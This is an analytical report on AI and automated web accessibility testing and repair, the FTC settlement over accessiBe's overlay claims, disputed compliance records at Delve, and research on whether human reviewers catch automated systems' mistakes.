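In *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair*, Oyelayo, Abushaqra and colleagues (2026) tested an AI model, Kimi K2.5, on 662 pages, half with known faults and half corrected versions. The model flagged 94 percent of the faulty pages and the automated checker axe-core flagged 93 percent, but only about half of the pages each tool flagged were faulty.

A program that flagged all 662 pages would have found every faulty page, and half of its flags would have been correct. Judged against that baseline, neither tool could tell faulty pages from corrected ones. But the researchers warn that some corrected pages may still contain faults, so the tools may have been right to flag some of them. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about how well the tools detect faults. The researchers also report strong results for certain kinds of fault, but these measure only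 how often the model agreed with axe-core.

Its results on repair are more useful. Across 308 pages, the model's changes cut the average number of detected faults per page from about 4 to 1.7. About 80 percent of the pages improved, but only 26 percent had no detected faults left, and about 30 percent of the repairs changed the page's structure. Allowing up to three attempts per page cost 52 percent more than allowing one and fully fixed slightly fewer pages. Because axe-core scored the repairs, adding "image of bill" to the sample bill would have counted as a success. The same problem arises with overlays, which are scripts that are supposed to repair a live website automatically.

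*From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (Wanscher, Lorensen and colleagues, 2026) tested small AI models that rewrote the styling of live websites, such as text size and color. In 100 trials, the changes improved a site 24 times and made it worse 20 times. These models run on a home computer and are much weaker than the leading ones, so the result doesn't show what the best AI can do. The researchers then built a step that accepts a change only if the number of detected faults falls. It rejected all 126 harmful changes in a test, but it can't prevent harm that its checks don't measure.

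Much of the older research is about models that companies have since replaced. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (Aljedaani and Mollik, 2026) reviewed 33 studies from a search that ended in November 2025, and 18 of them used GPT-4. Twenty-one studies covered image descriptions, and 11 covered keyboard problems. Their tasks and measures differed so much that averaging their detection rates would be meaningless.

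The review also found that few researchers had tested their tools with disabled people. Its list of participants shows that 9 of the 33 studies included disabled people. The two agent studies don't fill this gap, because they compared software with experts' judgements. Even a tool that agreed perfectly with WCAG would miss some barriers. Wanscher and colleagues cite an earlier study in which WCAG 2.0 covered only about half of the problems that blind users encountered.

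### Why a clean report is weaker evidence

Suppose the city's website has 20 barriers, and a tool has a 90 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent.

| Chance of finding each barrier | Average number missed out of 20 | Chance of finding all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 79% (InterA11y's average) | 4.2 | 1% |
| 86% (the 40 agents' average) | 2.8 | 5% |
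| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

The tool would have to find each barrier more than 99.7 percent of the time to have a 95 percent chance of finding all 20. A tool can therefore be very useful to developers and still not justify a claim that a site has no barriers.

Barriers on a real site are not independent. If all 20 came from one faulty menu that the city had copied onto 20 pages, the tool would probably find all of them or none. With a 90 percent detection rate, the chance of finding all 20 could be as high as 90 percent. The tool would still miss 2 on average, but it would tend to miss all 20 at once, which might exclude the same residents from every page. Running the same tool again would help little if it cannot detect that kind of fault.

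Adding a different tool can help more. Mishra and colleagues' agents found 67 of the 78 failures on their own. Combining the agents' reports with those of the AI model that could not interact with the page raised the total to 74, but it also raised the number of apparent false alarms from 53 to 63. Neither tool found the other 4 failures.

The value of a clean report also depends on how common the fault is. Suppose 50 of 100 payment forms have a keyboard fault. Before the test, the city's form then has a 50 percent chance of having the fault. A tool that detects about 53 percent of such faults finds 26 and misses 24. Suppose it also wrongly flags 3 of the 50 sound forms. Of the 29 forms it flags, 26 are faulty, so a reported failure would raise the chance that the city's form has the fault to 90 percent. Of the 71 forms with clean reports, 24 are faulty, so a clean report would lower that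 chance only to 34 percent.

A reported failure is easier to verify than a clean report. If a test reports that keyboard focus gets stuck in a form's date menu, a developer can go to the menu, press Tab and see whether the focus moves on. A clean report gives the developer nothing specific to check, so the only way to verify it is to test the form again by other means.

A clean report is more useful if it lists what the tool did not test. In one setup, Mishra and colleagues let an AI model answer "undetermined". The model gave that answer for 92 of the 250 records and found 46 of the 51 failures among the rest. A report that left out the 92 undetermined records would show a 90 percent detection rate, although the model found only 59 percent of all 78 failures.

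### What a scan of a million home pages measures

Automated checks are well suited to comparing large numbers of websites. The accessibility organization WebAIM publishes the WebAIM Million, an analysis of the top one million home pages. According to Wanscher and colleagues, the 2026 edition detected WCAG failures on 95.9 percent of the pages, with an average of 56.1 errors per page. Text with too little contrast appeared on 83.9 percent of the pages. Six kinds of error made up 96 percent of all errors detected and have been the most common for seven years.

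If the detected errors are real, at least 95.9 percent of these pages do not conform, because a single failure makes a page nonconforming. The other 4.1 percent, about 41,000 home pages, had no detected errors but may still have keyboard traps or misleading image descriptions.

The errors are concentrated in six kinds partly because software can count some errors more easily than others, such as faint text rather than confusing error messages across a million pages. The scan also covers only home pages, and a city's home page may be much more accessible than the form where residents pay their bills.

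FedScoop's *A Trump team wants to automate U.S. Web Design System accessibility testing* reports that accessibility errors increased in 2026 after years of gradual improvement, and that WebAIM concluded AI-assisted coding was probably one of the causes. Repeated scans are good evidence of the increase but weaker evidence of its cause, because a finished page usually doesn't show whether its developer used AI.

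### The US Web Design System dispute

In September 2026, a dispute arose over how much testing the federal government's own web team should automate. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the US Web Design System (USWDS), a free collection of tested website parts, such as buttons and form fields, that federal, state and local governments use. If the city built its own payment form, it could take the card-number field from this collection.

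The *U.S. General Services Administration Accessibility Conformance Report* (2025) states that the U.S. Web Design System (USWDS) team evaluated its components with both automated tools and manual testing. The team had audit reports for 45 of them. The USWDS documentation still advised web teams to do their own user testing on whole pages. A form can contain a well-made date field and still have a Tab order that reaches the "Pay" button before the card number.

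Matt Henry, former engineering lead of the USWDS team, writes in *USWDS is dead. Long live USWDS* that the team shrank from about 12 people to 2 in early 2025, after GSA ended a staffing contract. In August or early September 2026, GSA put the last full-time member, Anne Petersen, on leave. Robles (2026) reported on September 16 in *GSA’s web design system head replaced with Treasury AI engineer* that an engineer from the Treasury Department had replaced her.

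The new lead, Ryan Parker, soon published a list of priorities, including a plan to "automate as much accessibility testing as possible across current and future USWDS versions". His team also used AI tools to write and review code. According to FedScoop, the new team removed outside contributors and deleted comments.

Henry told FedScoop that only about 30 percent of accessibility testing can be reliably automated. Sheri Byrne-Haber, who founded the accessibility program at the software company VMware, said that AI alone detects only about half of violations. Neither explained how they arrived at their figure. Henry is also a party to the dispute, and his figure seems to refer to a share of the testing work rather than a share of violations.

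Both figures are plausible for rule-based checkers but too low for the best agents in 2026, which found about 80 to 86 percent of failures in tests that covered only some criteria, on saved pages. Henry also argued that nobody can automate an evaluation of what a disabled person would experience. He is right about testing with users, but agents can now do a good part of conformance testing, which is a separate task.

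Parker's plan might not abolish manual testing, since "as much as possible" could mean automating the routine checks and leaving the rest to experts, which would be sensible. In a GSA survey reported in FedScoop's *Agencies left website accessibility problems unfixed after GAO flagged them* (2026), 60 agencies said they had tested only about 37 percent of their public websites in the past year. More automated checks would be an improvement for sites that nobody tests. But it is unclear who would do the remaining work at USWDS. GSA had not answered FedScoop's questions about the plan, including whether the new team was consulting its accessibility experts, when FedScoop published its first article on September 25.

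Henry is also concerned that the new approach leaves testing to the web teams that use the system. He quotes a reply from the project's discussions that he believes AI wrote, which asks users to share their findings about a proposed feature. Small teams may not have anyone who can test it. Faults that reach the public can also go unfixed for a long time. According to FedScoop, government auditors posing as members of the public reported accessibility problems to 23 agencies, and 9 had not fixed them by May.

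On September 29, a coalition of dozens of software developers and former government employees published an open letter to GSA. FedScoop's *Websites ‘in jeopardy’ amid U.S. Web Design System takeover, coalition tells GSA* reports that the coalition made seven requests, including that GSA bring back former staff, restore the contributors' access, and maintain "rigorous manual accessibility testing and documented quality assurance". The coalition warned that one defect in the U.S. Web Design System could affect thousands of websites, but also noted that one central repair saves hundreds of teams from finding and fixing the same problem.

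That argument justifies more manual testing for a shared part than for a single page. If an expert spends a day testing a date field that 1,000 websites use, that is less than half a minute of work per website. An automated check that wrongly passes the field could leave an accessibility barrier on all 1,000.

FedScoop asked GSA for comment when it published the story. Two days later, Robles (2026) reported in *Technologists to create ‘trustworthy’ copy of GSA web design system* that technologists planned to make their own version of the design system. They can do so without GSA's permission because the code is public. Before installing each update, agencies that stay with the official version will need to find out how GSA tested it.

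## How do automated compliance claims end up without evidence?

An agency can ask GSA how it tested a web component, and it can also test the public code itself. Many buyers of compliance products have neither asked how the product was tested nor tested it themselves. They paid for a script, a certificate or a finished report and accepted the seller's word that they were now compliant.

An automated compliance claim can lack evidence because the tests skipped some requirements or the website has changed since they ran. Meeting WCAG may not establish that the website complies with the law. Someone may also have invented the records behind a report, or the supposedly independent reviewer may depend on the seller.

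### Promising every requirement

Suppose a salesperson offers the city an overlay as a quick repair for its website. The city installs it by pasting one line of code into its pages. The overlay changes how the pages look and behave in each visitor's browser but leaves the faulty code underneath unchanged. The Israeli company accessiBe has sold one such overlay, accessWidget, since 2019. Most customers bought the plan for sites under 1,000 pages, at $490 a year.

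The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, investigated these sales. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, accessiBe advertised that a panel for adjusting fonts, spacing and contrast covered 30 percent of WCAG's requirements immediately, and that its AI handled the other 70 percent within 48 hours. In another video, the company's former chief executive gave the split as 20 and 80 percent. Both splits added up to the full coverage that conformance requires, but a buyer could not have checked either one without a list of the criteria behind it.

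The FTC relied on manual tests of websites with the overlay installed, including those of banks, restaurants and medical practices. It alleged failures in many of the components that accessiBe had promised to repair.

| What accessiBe advertised | What the FTC alleged on some websites |
|---|---|
| Accurate descriptions of images | A picture of chicken on a white plate had the description "cooked food on green ceramic plate" |
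| Keyboard navigation | Users could not move to another month in a reservation form |
| Accessible forms | A screen reader announced a 20 percent down payment only as "text" |
| Accessible menus | A screen reader announced the dessert tab as selected while the page described appetizers |
| Accessible buttons | A screen reader announced a five-star rating as a "previous" button |

The FTC also alleged that tables lacked properly coded headers and that videos lacked captions. These examples are enough to refute a promise about "any website", but they don't show how often the overlay failed, because the FTC did not give the number of sites tested or the share that failed. Better evidence comes from accessiBe's own testers, who, according to the FTC, found errors on nearly all the websites with accessWidget that they checked by hand.

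Unless customers bought additional services, accessWidget did not repair PDFs, audio, video or certain graphics. It also did not repair pages on another company's domain unless that company had installed it too. If the city's billing vendor hosts the payment form on its own domain, for example, an overlay on the city's website would leave the card-number field without a name. The FTC alleged that accessiBe mentioned these limits, if at all, in its terms of service, blog posts and minor web pages.

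In its response, *Making the internet more accessible for everyone*, accessiBe rejects the allegations. It argues that the FTC relied on outdated information from 2019 to 2022 and may have used flawed testing methods, and that outside experts could not reproduce many of the errors. Old errors can be hard to reproduce because both the websites and the overlay change, so the experts' failure to reproduce them doesn't show that the FTC's testers were wrong. The response does not address the errors that accessiBe's own testers allegedly found.

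### Keeping up with a changing website

The company also promised that accessWidget would rescan each website every 24 hours and fix any problems in new content. The FTC treated this as a separate claim. It needs its own evidence because a test of a site's current pages doesn't show how the product will handle content added later.

Daily scans do not show that a website complies if they keep missing the same kinds of fault. Suppose a city publishes 20 pages a week, and each week one of those pages has a keyboard trap that the scanner cannot detect. After a year, the website has 52 pages with traps, and the scanner has produced 365 clean reports. The number of reports makes the compliance claim look well supported, although none of the scans tested for keyboard traps.

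An update to the overlay can also break a page that nobody at the city has touched. To support a continuing claim, someone has to repeat the relevant checks, including the manual ones, after each important change. That costs much more than a nightly scan, which is probably why the promise of automatic upkeep was attractive.

### What the FTC order requires

Under American advertising law, a company must have evidence for a factual claim, called substantiation, before it makes the claim. The FTC alleged that accessiBe's claims about WCAG were "false or misleading or were not substantiated". Under the substantiation requirement, a vendor that makes such claims without properly testing its product can break the law even if nobody proves that the product fails.

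The FTC's commissioners accepted a proposed settlement with accessiBe by 5 votes to 0 in January 2025 and, after a public comment period, approved the final order by 3 votes to 0 (FTC, 2025). The order, dated April 21, 2025, required accessiBe to pay $1 million. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and no court has ruled on them in the FTC's case.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* sets a substantiation test for claims about what accessiBe's automated products do, including claims that they can make any website conform to WCAG or keep it conforming. Each claim must not mislead, and the company must have and rely on supporting evidence when it makes the claim. Qualified people must have gathered and evaluated that evidence objectively, using methods that their profession accepts as accurate. The evidence must also be sufficient when judged against everything relevant that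 is known, so a company could not pass by keeping ten favorable results and ignoring fifty unfavorable ones.

accessiBe must keep the evidence it relied on for a claim, along with any tests or complaints that cast doubt on it, for five years after it last makes the claim. An FTC investigator could therefore compare the advertisement with what the company's testers found.

Under the order, the company can still sell accessWidget, and it can even claim that the product makes any website conform if it can prove it. Proving that would be very hard. If the company tested 200 randomly chosen websites and found no failures, it could be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below about 1.5 percent, but a claim about "any website" allows no failures. It could more easily support a narrow claim, such as that visitors can use the panel to enlarge ordinary text. The company must also tell customers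 before they pay that the product does not repair pages on outside domains where it is not installed.

Critics thought the payment was too small. Roselli (2025), in *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe*, called it a pittance beside the company's reported 2024 revenue of $51.3 million, of which it is about 2 percent. Roselli has campaigned against overlays for years, and another vendor once sued him, but the comparison is easy to check. An advertisement in the FTC's evidence claimed 167,743 customers. If the FTC divided the payment equally among that many, each would receive about $6.

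Some commenters on the settlement also asked for more. FTC (2025) argued in reply to one of them that the order gave comprehensive relief overall, and pointed to the evidence accessiBe would need for future claims. The order lasts at least 20 years, and each violation could cost up to $51,744 when the FTC announced the settlement. The order does not bind other overlay vendors, though the general ban on deceptive advertising still applies to them.

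Because the case was about advertising, the order doesn't require anyone to repair a website. In a comment reproduced in LFLegal's *Beware of AI Accessibility Promises* (2025), disability rights lawyer Lainey Feingold argued that overlays interfere with the tools blind people already use. A truthful advertisement would warn buyers about an overlay's limits but not help a blind customer whose screen reader stops working properly on the page.

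### From WCAG to the law

The same advertisements promised compliance with the ADA. In its response, accessiBe points out that the FTC did not challenge its technology's ability to make websites comply with that law. None of the FTC's three counts addresses ADA compliance, but that is not evidence that the promise was true.

Most disputes over overlays involve private businesses, and the part of the ADA that covers them has no technical standard for websites, so even a perfect WCAG result would not automatically defeat a legal claim. Regulators also disagree about how far a business's duty extends. Roselli notes that two FTC commissioners supported the settlement without endorsing the view that the ADA or WCAG makes a business responsible for the outside domains its site uses.

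Plaintiffs filed more than 3,000 website accessibility suits in federal court in 2025, according to Egan (2026). Businesses often bought overlays to avoid such suits. But plaintiffs sued more than 1,000 companies with overlays or similar widgets in 2024, and 119 in May 2025 alone, according to figures Feingold cites from UsableNet, an accessibility company. A business with an overlay can therefore still be sued, but finding out whether the overlay makes a suit more or less likely would require comparing suit rates for similar businesses with and without overlays.

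Some of these businesses then sued the vendor. The online florist Bloomsybox subscribed to UserWay's overlay in July 2023, and a disabled customer sued the florist that December, according to LFLegal (2025). Bloomsybox brought a proposed class action against UserWay. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Report and Recommendation* lists breach of contract and consumer fraud among its claims.

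Tribeca Skin Center, a small dermatology practice in New York, bought accessiBe's accessWidget for $490 in August 2022 and renewed it a year later, according to LFLegal (2024). In January 2024, a plaintiff sued the practice over its website, and that June the practice filed a class action against accessiBe (*Class Action Complaint*, 2024). Two other businesses, Dillon Music and Safe Life Defense, later joined the case.

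All three had received a "Litigation Support Package". According to *Two SDNY Decisions in One Week Show Courts Are Done Messing around* (2026), a commentary on two New York rulings, it consisted of an audit report stating that the website complied, an assertion that the lawsuit was invalid, and a referral to lawyers the customer would have to pay. Silktide (2026), a company that also sells accessibility software, describes accessiBe's promises similarly.

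On March 31, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed most of the businesses' claims, including those for breach of warranty, but let the main contract claim continue. The terms of service limited accessiBe's liability to $50 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Under New York law, a limit that low cannot protect a company that was grossly negligent. The judge found gross negligence plausible because the businesses alleged that accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly every website. A judge assumes at this stage that the allegations are true, so the businesses would still have to prove them.

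The company says in its defense that no customer has ever lost a court case because accessWidget failed to support the accessibility of its website. That may be true, but the claim would leave out any customer that paid to settle. The company also cites *Erkan v. Hidalgo*, a case against a New York medical practice. According to accessiBe's *A court’s landmark ruling affirmed accessWidget’s role in advancing accessibility*, the judge relied on improvements to the practice's website "and the site's use of an accessibility widget" when dismissing the case. The widget was only one of several measures, so the ruling doesn't show that it would have been enough alone.

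*Jones v. Moscot*, the other case in the New York commentary, involved more useful evidence. A blind man claimed that barriers on the website of Moscot, an eyewear company, had stopped him from buying sunglasses. Moscot asked the accessibility firm it had worked with since 2023 to investigate each alleged barrier. The firm found that none prevented a screen reader user from buying the sunglasses, and Moscot fixed one minor fault. The plaintiff offered no evidence in reply, and Judge Paul Oetken dismissed the case in March 2026.

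Moscot had to show only that the alleged violations were gone and unlikely to return, not that its whole website met WCAG. According to the commentary, the judge also gave considerable weight to the website's high accessibility score, although a score proves nothing about conformance. If the plaintiff had hired his own tester, the result might have been different.

### Records that may not be real

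A test can cover the right requirements and still be worthless if someone invented the results. In March 2026, an anonymous author accused Delve of inventing test results. Delve, a startup founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 reports, in which an independent accountant assesses a company's security controls.

DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, describes working for one of Delve's customers and sharing information with others after an exposed spreadsheet made hundreds of confidential audit reports accessible. The author alleges that Delve's platform supplied minutes for board meetings that never took place, three ready-made security incidents for an emergency exercise, and the same ten business risks for every customer, and that a customer could accept all of this material by clicking through the forms.

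Delve also gave customers a public "trust page" for listing their security measures. According to DeepDelver, this page was already filled in before the customer had done any work. The page for DeepDelver's company listed a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, and data recovery exercises, although the company had done neither.

The low price might have been a warning. DeepDelver's company negotiated it down from $15,000 to $6,000, which also covered another certification and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the full $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, that would have been $30 an hour for specialist work.

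Delve denies the accusations. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, reports Delve's response that the supposedly fabricated evidence consisted of standard templates. A blank template for board minutes helps a company record a meeting, but one that already contains the discussion and decisions makes it easy to record a meeting that never happened. Whether the allegation is true depends on which kind Delve supplied and what it told customers to do with it.

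DeepDelver has firsthand experience but is also an unhappy customer, and admits that their own company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because it lacked time to rewrite them. If the account is right, some customers helped create the false records. DeepDelver also recalls that Delve's AI assistant described the evidence in the platform as insufficient more than half the time, but people apparently clicked past those warnings.

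IANS reports that an analysis of the leaked documents found nearly identical standard wording, including the same grammatical errors, in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. All 259 Type 2 reports, which cover how controls worked over a period, stated the auditor's conclusions in identical words, with the same word missing from one sentence.

Auditors commonly use standard wording in their opinions, which could partly explain these figures. A repeated mistake shows that the reports came from a common text, but not who wrote it or whether an auditor tested anything. DeepDelver's claim about timing would be stronger evidence. Conclusions written in March for a report covering January to June cannot rest on tests of what happened in May. File histories and the auditors' working papers could confirm or refute the claim.

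As of May 2026, Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, still described the matter as unfolding and noted that Delve disputed the claims. The claims should therefore be read as allegations, not as findings by a court, a regulator or the accounting profession.

The commentary also advises suspicion when dozens of organizations all report no security incidents. If each of 50 companies independently had a 10 percent chance of an incident during the audit period, the chance that none of them had one would be about half of 1 percent. A buyer who sees only one report cannot notice this pattern, but a regulator or professional body with access to many could.

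### Who vouches for the result?

Delve also defends itself by saying that independent auditors, not Delve, issue SOC 2 reports and are responsible for the final opinions. DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the test procedures and conclusions itself and that the auditors merely signed them. DeepDelver also claims that more than 99 percent of Delve's customers went through two audit firms over six months. Delve replies that customers can choose their auditors and that other companies widely use the firms in its network.

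An audit firm that depends on one platform for most of its business may hesitate to fail that platform's customers, although sending many customers to the same firm isn't proof of misconduct. An independent auditor also needs to choose what to test. Suppose 200 people left a company and it closed 30 of their accounts late. A random sample of 25 accounts would miss all 30 late ones only about 1 percent of the time. If the company or its software supplier picks the 25, the sample could miss them every time, even if all the records are real.

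The lack of independence was cruder in the accessiBe case, where the company paid for favorable articles about its product. In September 2020, Webdesigner Depot published a review that accessiBe had bought for $1,900 and approved in advance. After readers complained, the site added a small-print disclosure at the end. accessiBe also paid $850 for a similar article on uxplanet.org. According to the FTC, it hired a marketing firm to produce more of them and to push criticism further down Google's search results.

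A business owner who searched for accessWidget might have found several articles that seemed to confirm the company's claims but only repeated them, without any new tests. The FTC's order bars accessiBe from presenting paid reviews as independent and requires it to clearly disclose any connection that consumers would not expect it to have with an endorser.

The vendor usually writes an accessibility conformance report itself, and most buyers know this. The vendor marks each WCAG criterion as supported, partially supported, not supported or not applicable, and adds remarks. Software can fill in many of these entries from scanner results. The report can mislead the city even if the vendor is honest.

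| Entry in the vendor's report | What it might hide | How the city could check |
|---|---|---|
| "Supports" for Name, Role, Value | The vendor tested the sign-in page but not the card page | Complete a payment with a screen reader and inspect the code of each field |
| "Partially supports" for Keyboard | The one exception is the "Pay" button | Pay a bill without using a mouse |
| "Supports" for Contrast | The vendor tested its default colors, and the city uses its own | Measure the contrast on the city's pages |
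| "Not applicable" for captions | The vendor has since added a help video | Look for video in the current version |

If nobody at the city tests the form, the city might repeat the vendor's claim in its own accessibility statement, and a neighboring city might then cite that statement when buying the same form. The three documents would agree, but all of them would depend on the vendor's original test.

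Many public buyers seem unprepared to check vendors' accessibility claims. EdSurge (2026) reports a survey by the National School Public Relations Association in which fewer than half of school districts prioritized digital accessibility or had procedures for vetting vendors on it. Sambhavi Chandrashekar, who leads accessibility at the learning software company D2L, doubted that any American school district had a full inventory of its inaccessible apps, forms and content. A district cannot verify a vendor's report on an app it doesn't know it uses.

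A small test can expose an unreliable report. IANS advises companies to pick 5 to 10 of their claimed security controls at random and verify that current evidence exists for each. The same method works for a conformance report. Suppose it has 40 entries marked "Supports", of which 8 are wrong. Testing 5 random entries would reveal at least one error about 69 percent of the time, and testing 10 would reveal one about 92 percent of the time. If only one entry were wrong, testing 10 would find it 25 percent of the time. Spot checks can show that a report is unreliable, but they can't replace full testing of a service that residents depend on.

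### When a failing grade goes too far

A negative claim can also go further than its evidence supports. In April 2026, shortly before the original Title II deadline, EdSurge asked AAAtraq, which sells disability-related legal compliance services, to assess about 20 of the largest schools in seven states. The company gave 88 percent of them an "F", its lowest grade, and reported missing image descriptions, poor contrast and missing accessibility statements.

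The company's AI assessment did not cover all of WCAG and, according to EdSurge, was meant only as a rough barometer. Incomplete coverage matters less for a failing grade than for a passing one, because a single real failure rules out conformance. But EdSurge does not report whether a person confirmed the AI's findings.

AAAtraq graded the schools against its own benchmark for legal exposure, so an "F" doesn't measure how many WCAG criteria a website failed or how badly the failures affected students. A website could also lose marks for things that the Title II rule allows, because the rule doesn't require an accessibility statement and exempts some old PDFs from its technical standard.

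AAAtraq's chief executive, Lawrence Shaw, said that many schools had left themselves open to legal action. He may be right, since students could already sue under the general terms of the ADA. But a website scan cannot establish whether a particular school broke the law, because that depends on what its students could not do and what help the school offered them. AAAtraq also sells services to organizations worried about legal risk, so it can benefit from low grades much as an overlay vendor benefits from high ones.

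The sample also had only about 20 schools, so each one changes the result by roughly 5 percentage points. These were the largest schools in seven states and may differ from schools in the rest of the country. A school that received an "F" would learn more from a list of the failed criteria and the pages where they occurred. A developer could then check each reported missing image description, fix the real errors and dispute the rest.

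## Does human approval catch the tool's mistakes?

The finance director who noticed that a $40,000 grant was missing from an AI model's draft did what supporters of human approval expect of a reviewer. Studies of how often reviewers catch such mistakes, mostly in fields other than accessibility, have had mixed results. Some reviewers accept a system's output without enough scrutiny, a tendency called automation bias. Others lack the skill to recognize a wrong answer, or recognize it but can't get anyone to fix it.

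### Experiments with officials and professionals

The best-known experiments on public officials are older than today's AI models. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants chose which teacher's contract a school should not renew. They saw predictions of the teachers' performance and other information that cast doubt on those predictions. Some believed the predictions came from an algorithm, and others believed they came from a human expert.

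The first two experiments tested 605 and 904 members of the public, and the third tested 1,345 civil servants. None of the groups followed the algorithm more readily than the human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. But people who accepted bad advice equally often from both sources would not have counted as biased, even though they would have let mistakes through.

The group of 904 was more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that the civil servants were more careful because of a recent scandal, in which Dutch tax officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment could not test it.

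*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025) reports an experiment in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Participants who received recommendations from a discriminatory system were as likely to follow them as those who received recommendations from a system designed to be fair. In later interviews and workshops, some participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so a reviewer may notice a problem and still not think it is their job to correct it.

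Training people to use AI does not necessarily enable them to catch its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half received sound advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The physicians with sound advice scored 85 percent on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73 percent. The sample is small, but the participants were qualified and working in their own field.

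How much work a correction takes also matters. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 participants review an AI system's suggestions. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. An accessibility tester who has to write a new image description every time she rejects the tool's version therefore has a reason to accept "image of bill". In the same study, people who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than people who liked it.

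### When errors are rare

Suppose an AI model produces 100 findings about the city's website, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 6 of the 10 but also changes 3 correct findings to wrong ones. The city ends up with 7 errors instead of 10, a modest improvement for the work of reading 100 findings.

If a newer model makes only 2 errors, and the same reviewer corrects one of them but still makes 3 correct findings wrong, the city ends up with 4 errors instead of the 2 it would have had without her. This may happen fairly often. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better.

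People also find rare errors harder to notice. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Reading a compliance report is a different task, but a reviewer who has approved 200 correct entries in a row will probably read the next one less carefully than the first.

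These results don't support removing people from accessibility decisions. The experiments compared answers with known correct ones, and there is no known correct answer to whether a $90,000 repair is an undue burden. The results are most relevant to checks and findings, where a city can plant known faults in the reports its reviewers receive and measure whether the reviewers reduce errors.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

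Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argues that they depend on people to correct an algorithm's mistakes, which most research shows people do poorly. The requirement therefore gives less protection than it appears to. It also does harm, because officials can defend a faulty tool by pointing to the person who reviews it. Responsibility then moves from the people who chose the tool to the employee who uses it.

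Suppose a city council worries that an AI model will understate how much the city could spend on accessibility. The vendor replies that a human approves every result. If that satisfies the council, it may buy a model it would otherwise have rejected, even though nobody has tested whether the approvals catch such errors.

Green argues that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight they propose works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could not adopt the tool without approval.

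Some field evidence is more favorable to human review than Green's argument suggests. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a risk score to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. These workers had information of their own, such as what the caller had told them, which a reviewer who sees only the model's output lacks.

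Another reply is that a human reviewer can be useful without correcting many errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists other roles for a reviewer, including giving reasons, treating the affected person with dignity, slowing a process down and taking responsibility. A blind resident who objects to the city's decision may need someone to hear her objection and explain the decision, whatever that person's error rate. This reply is sound, but a city that relies on it should say that it employs the reviewer for those purposes and find another way to control errors.

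Green's argument is strongest against policies that require human approval without testing whether it works. It doesn't show that human review always fails. His proposed replacement depends on careful review by agencies and the public, who can neglect that work too.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone is designed to collapse in a crash so that the passengers survive. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) applies the term to the person nearest to an automated system, who takes the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. The blame protects the reputation of the technology and of the organization that built it.

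One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, suddenly had to do so with confusing instrument readings. They made serious mistakes, but the airline and the manufacturer had created a job in which pilots mostly watched a machine and had to take over when flying was most difficult.

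A city could put its accessibility coordinator in a similar position. Suppose she must approve 400 AI-written findings in an eight-hour day, or one every minute or so. She has no time to open the pages and can't delay a launch. If a blind resident sues over the payment form, the vendor and the city manager can both point to her initials in the approval log. The lawsuit would still be against the city, but she might lose her job over an error she had no realistic chance of finding.

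Elish's concept comes from case studies, so it doesn't show how often reviewers are unfairly blamed. The concept also doesn't excuse every reviewer. An official who has the time, evidence and power to refuse, but signs twelve drafts in four minutes, deserves much of the blame. Whether that blame is fair is separate from the legal effect of signing without reading.

### Accessibility experts also disagree

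A human reviewer can catch a tool's mistakes only if she can tell a pass from a failure, and even experts often disagree about WCAG. Under the working standard, a criterion was testable if at least 80 percent of knowledgeable evaluators would reach the same conclusion. Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper (2010) tested this in *Testability and Validity of WCAG 2.0* by having 22 experts and 27 non-experts evaluate four fairly complex web pages.

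The experts did not reach 80 percent agreement on about half of the success criteria. They produced 20 percent false positives and missed 32 percent of the true problems, while the non-experts produced 42 percent false positives and missed 49 percent. If two experts each missed 32 percent of the problems independently, they would both miss only about 10 percent. But they would probably overlook some of the same difficult problems, so a second opinion would help less than that.

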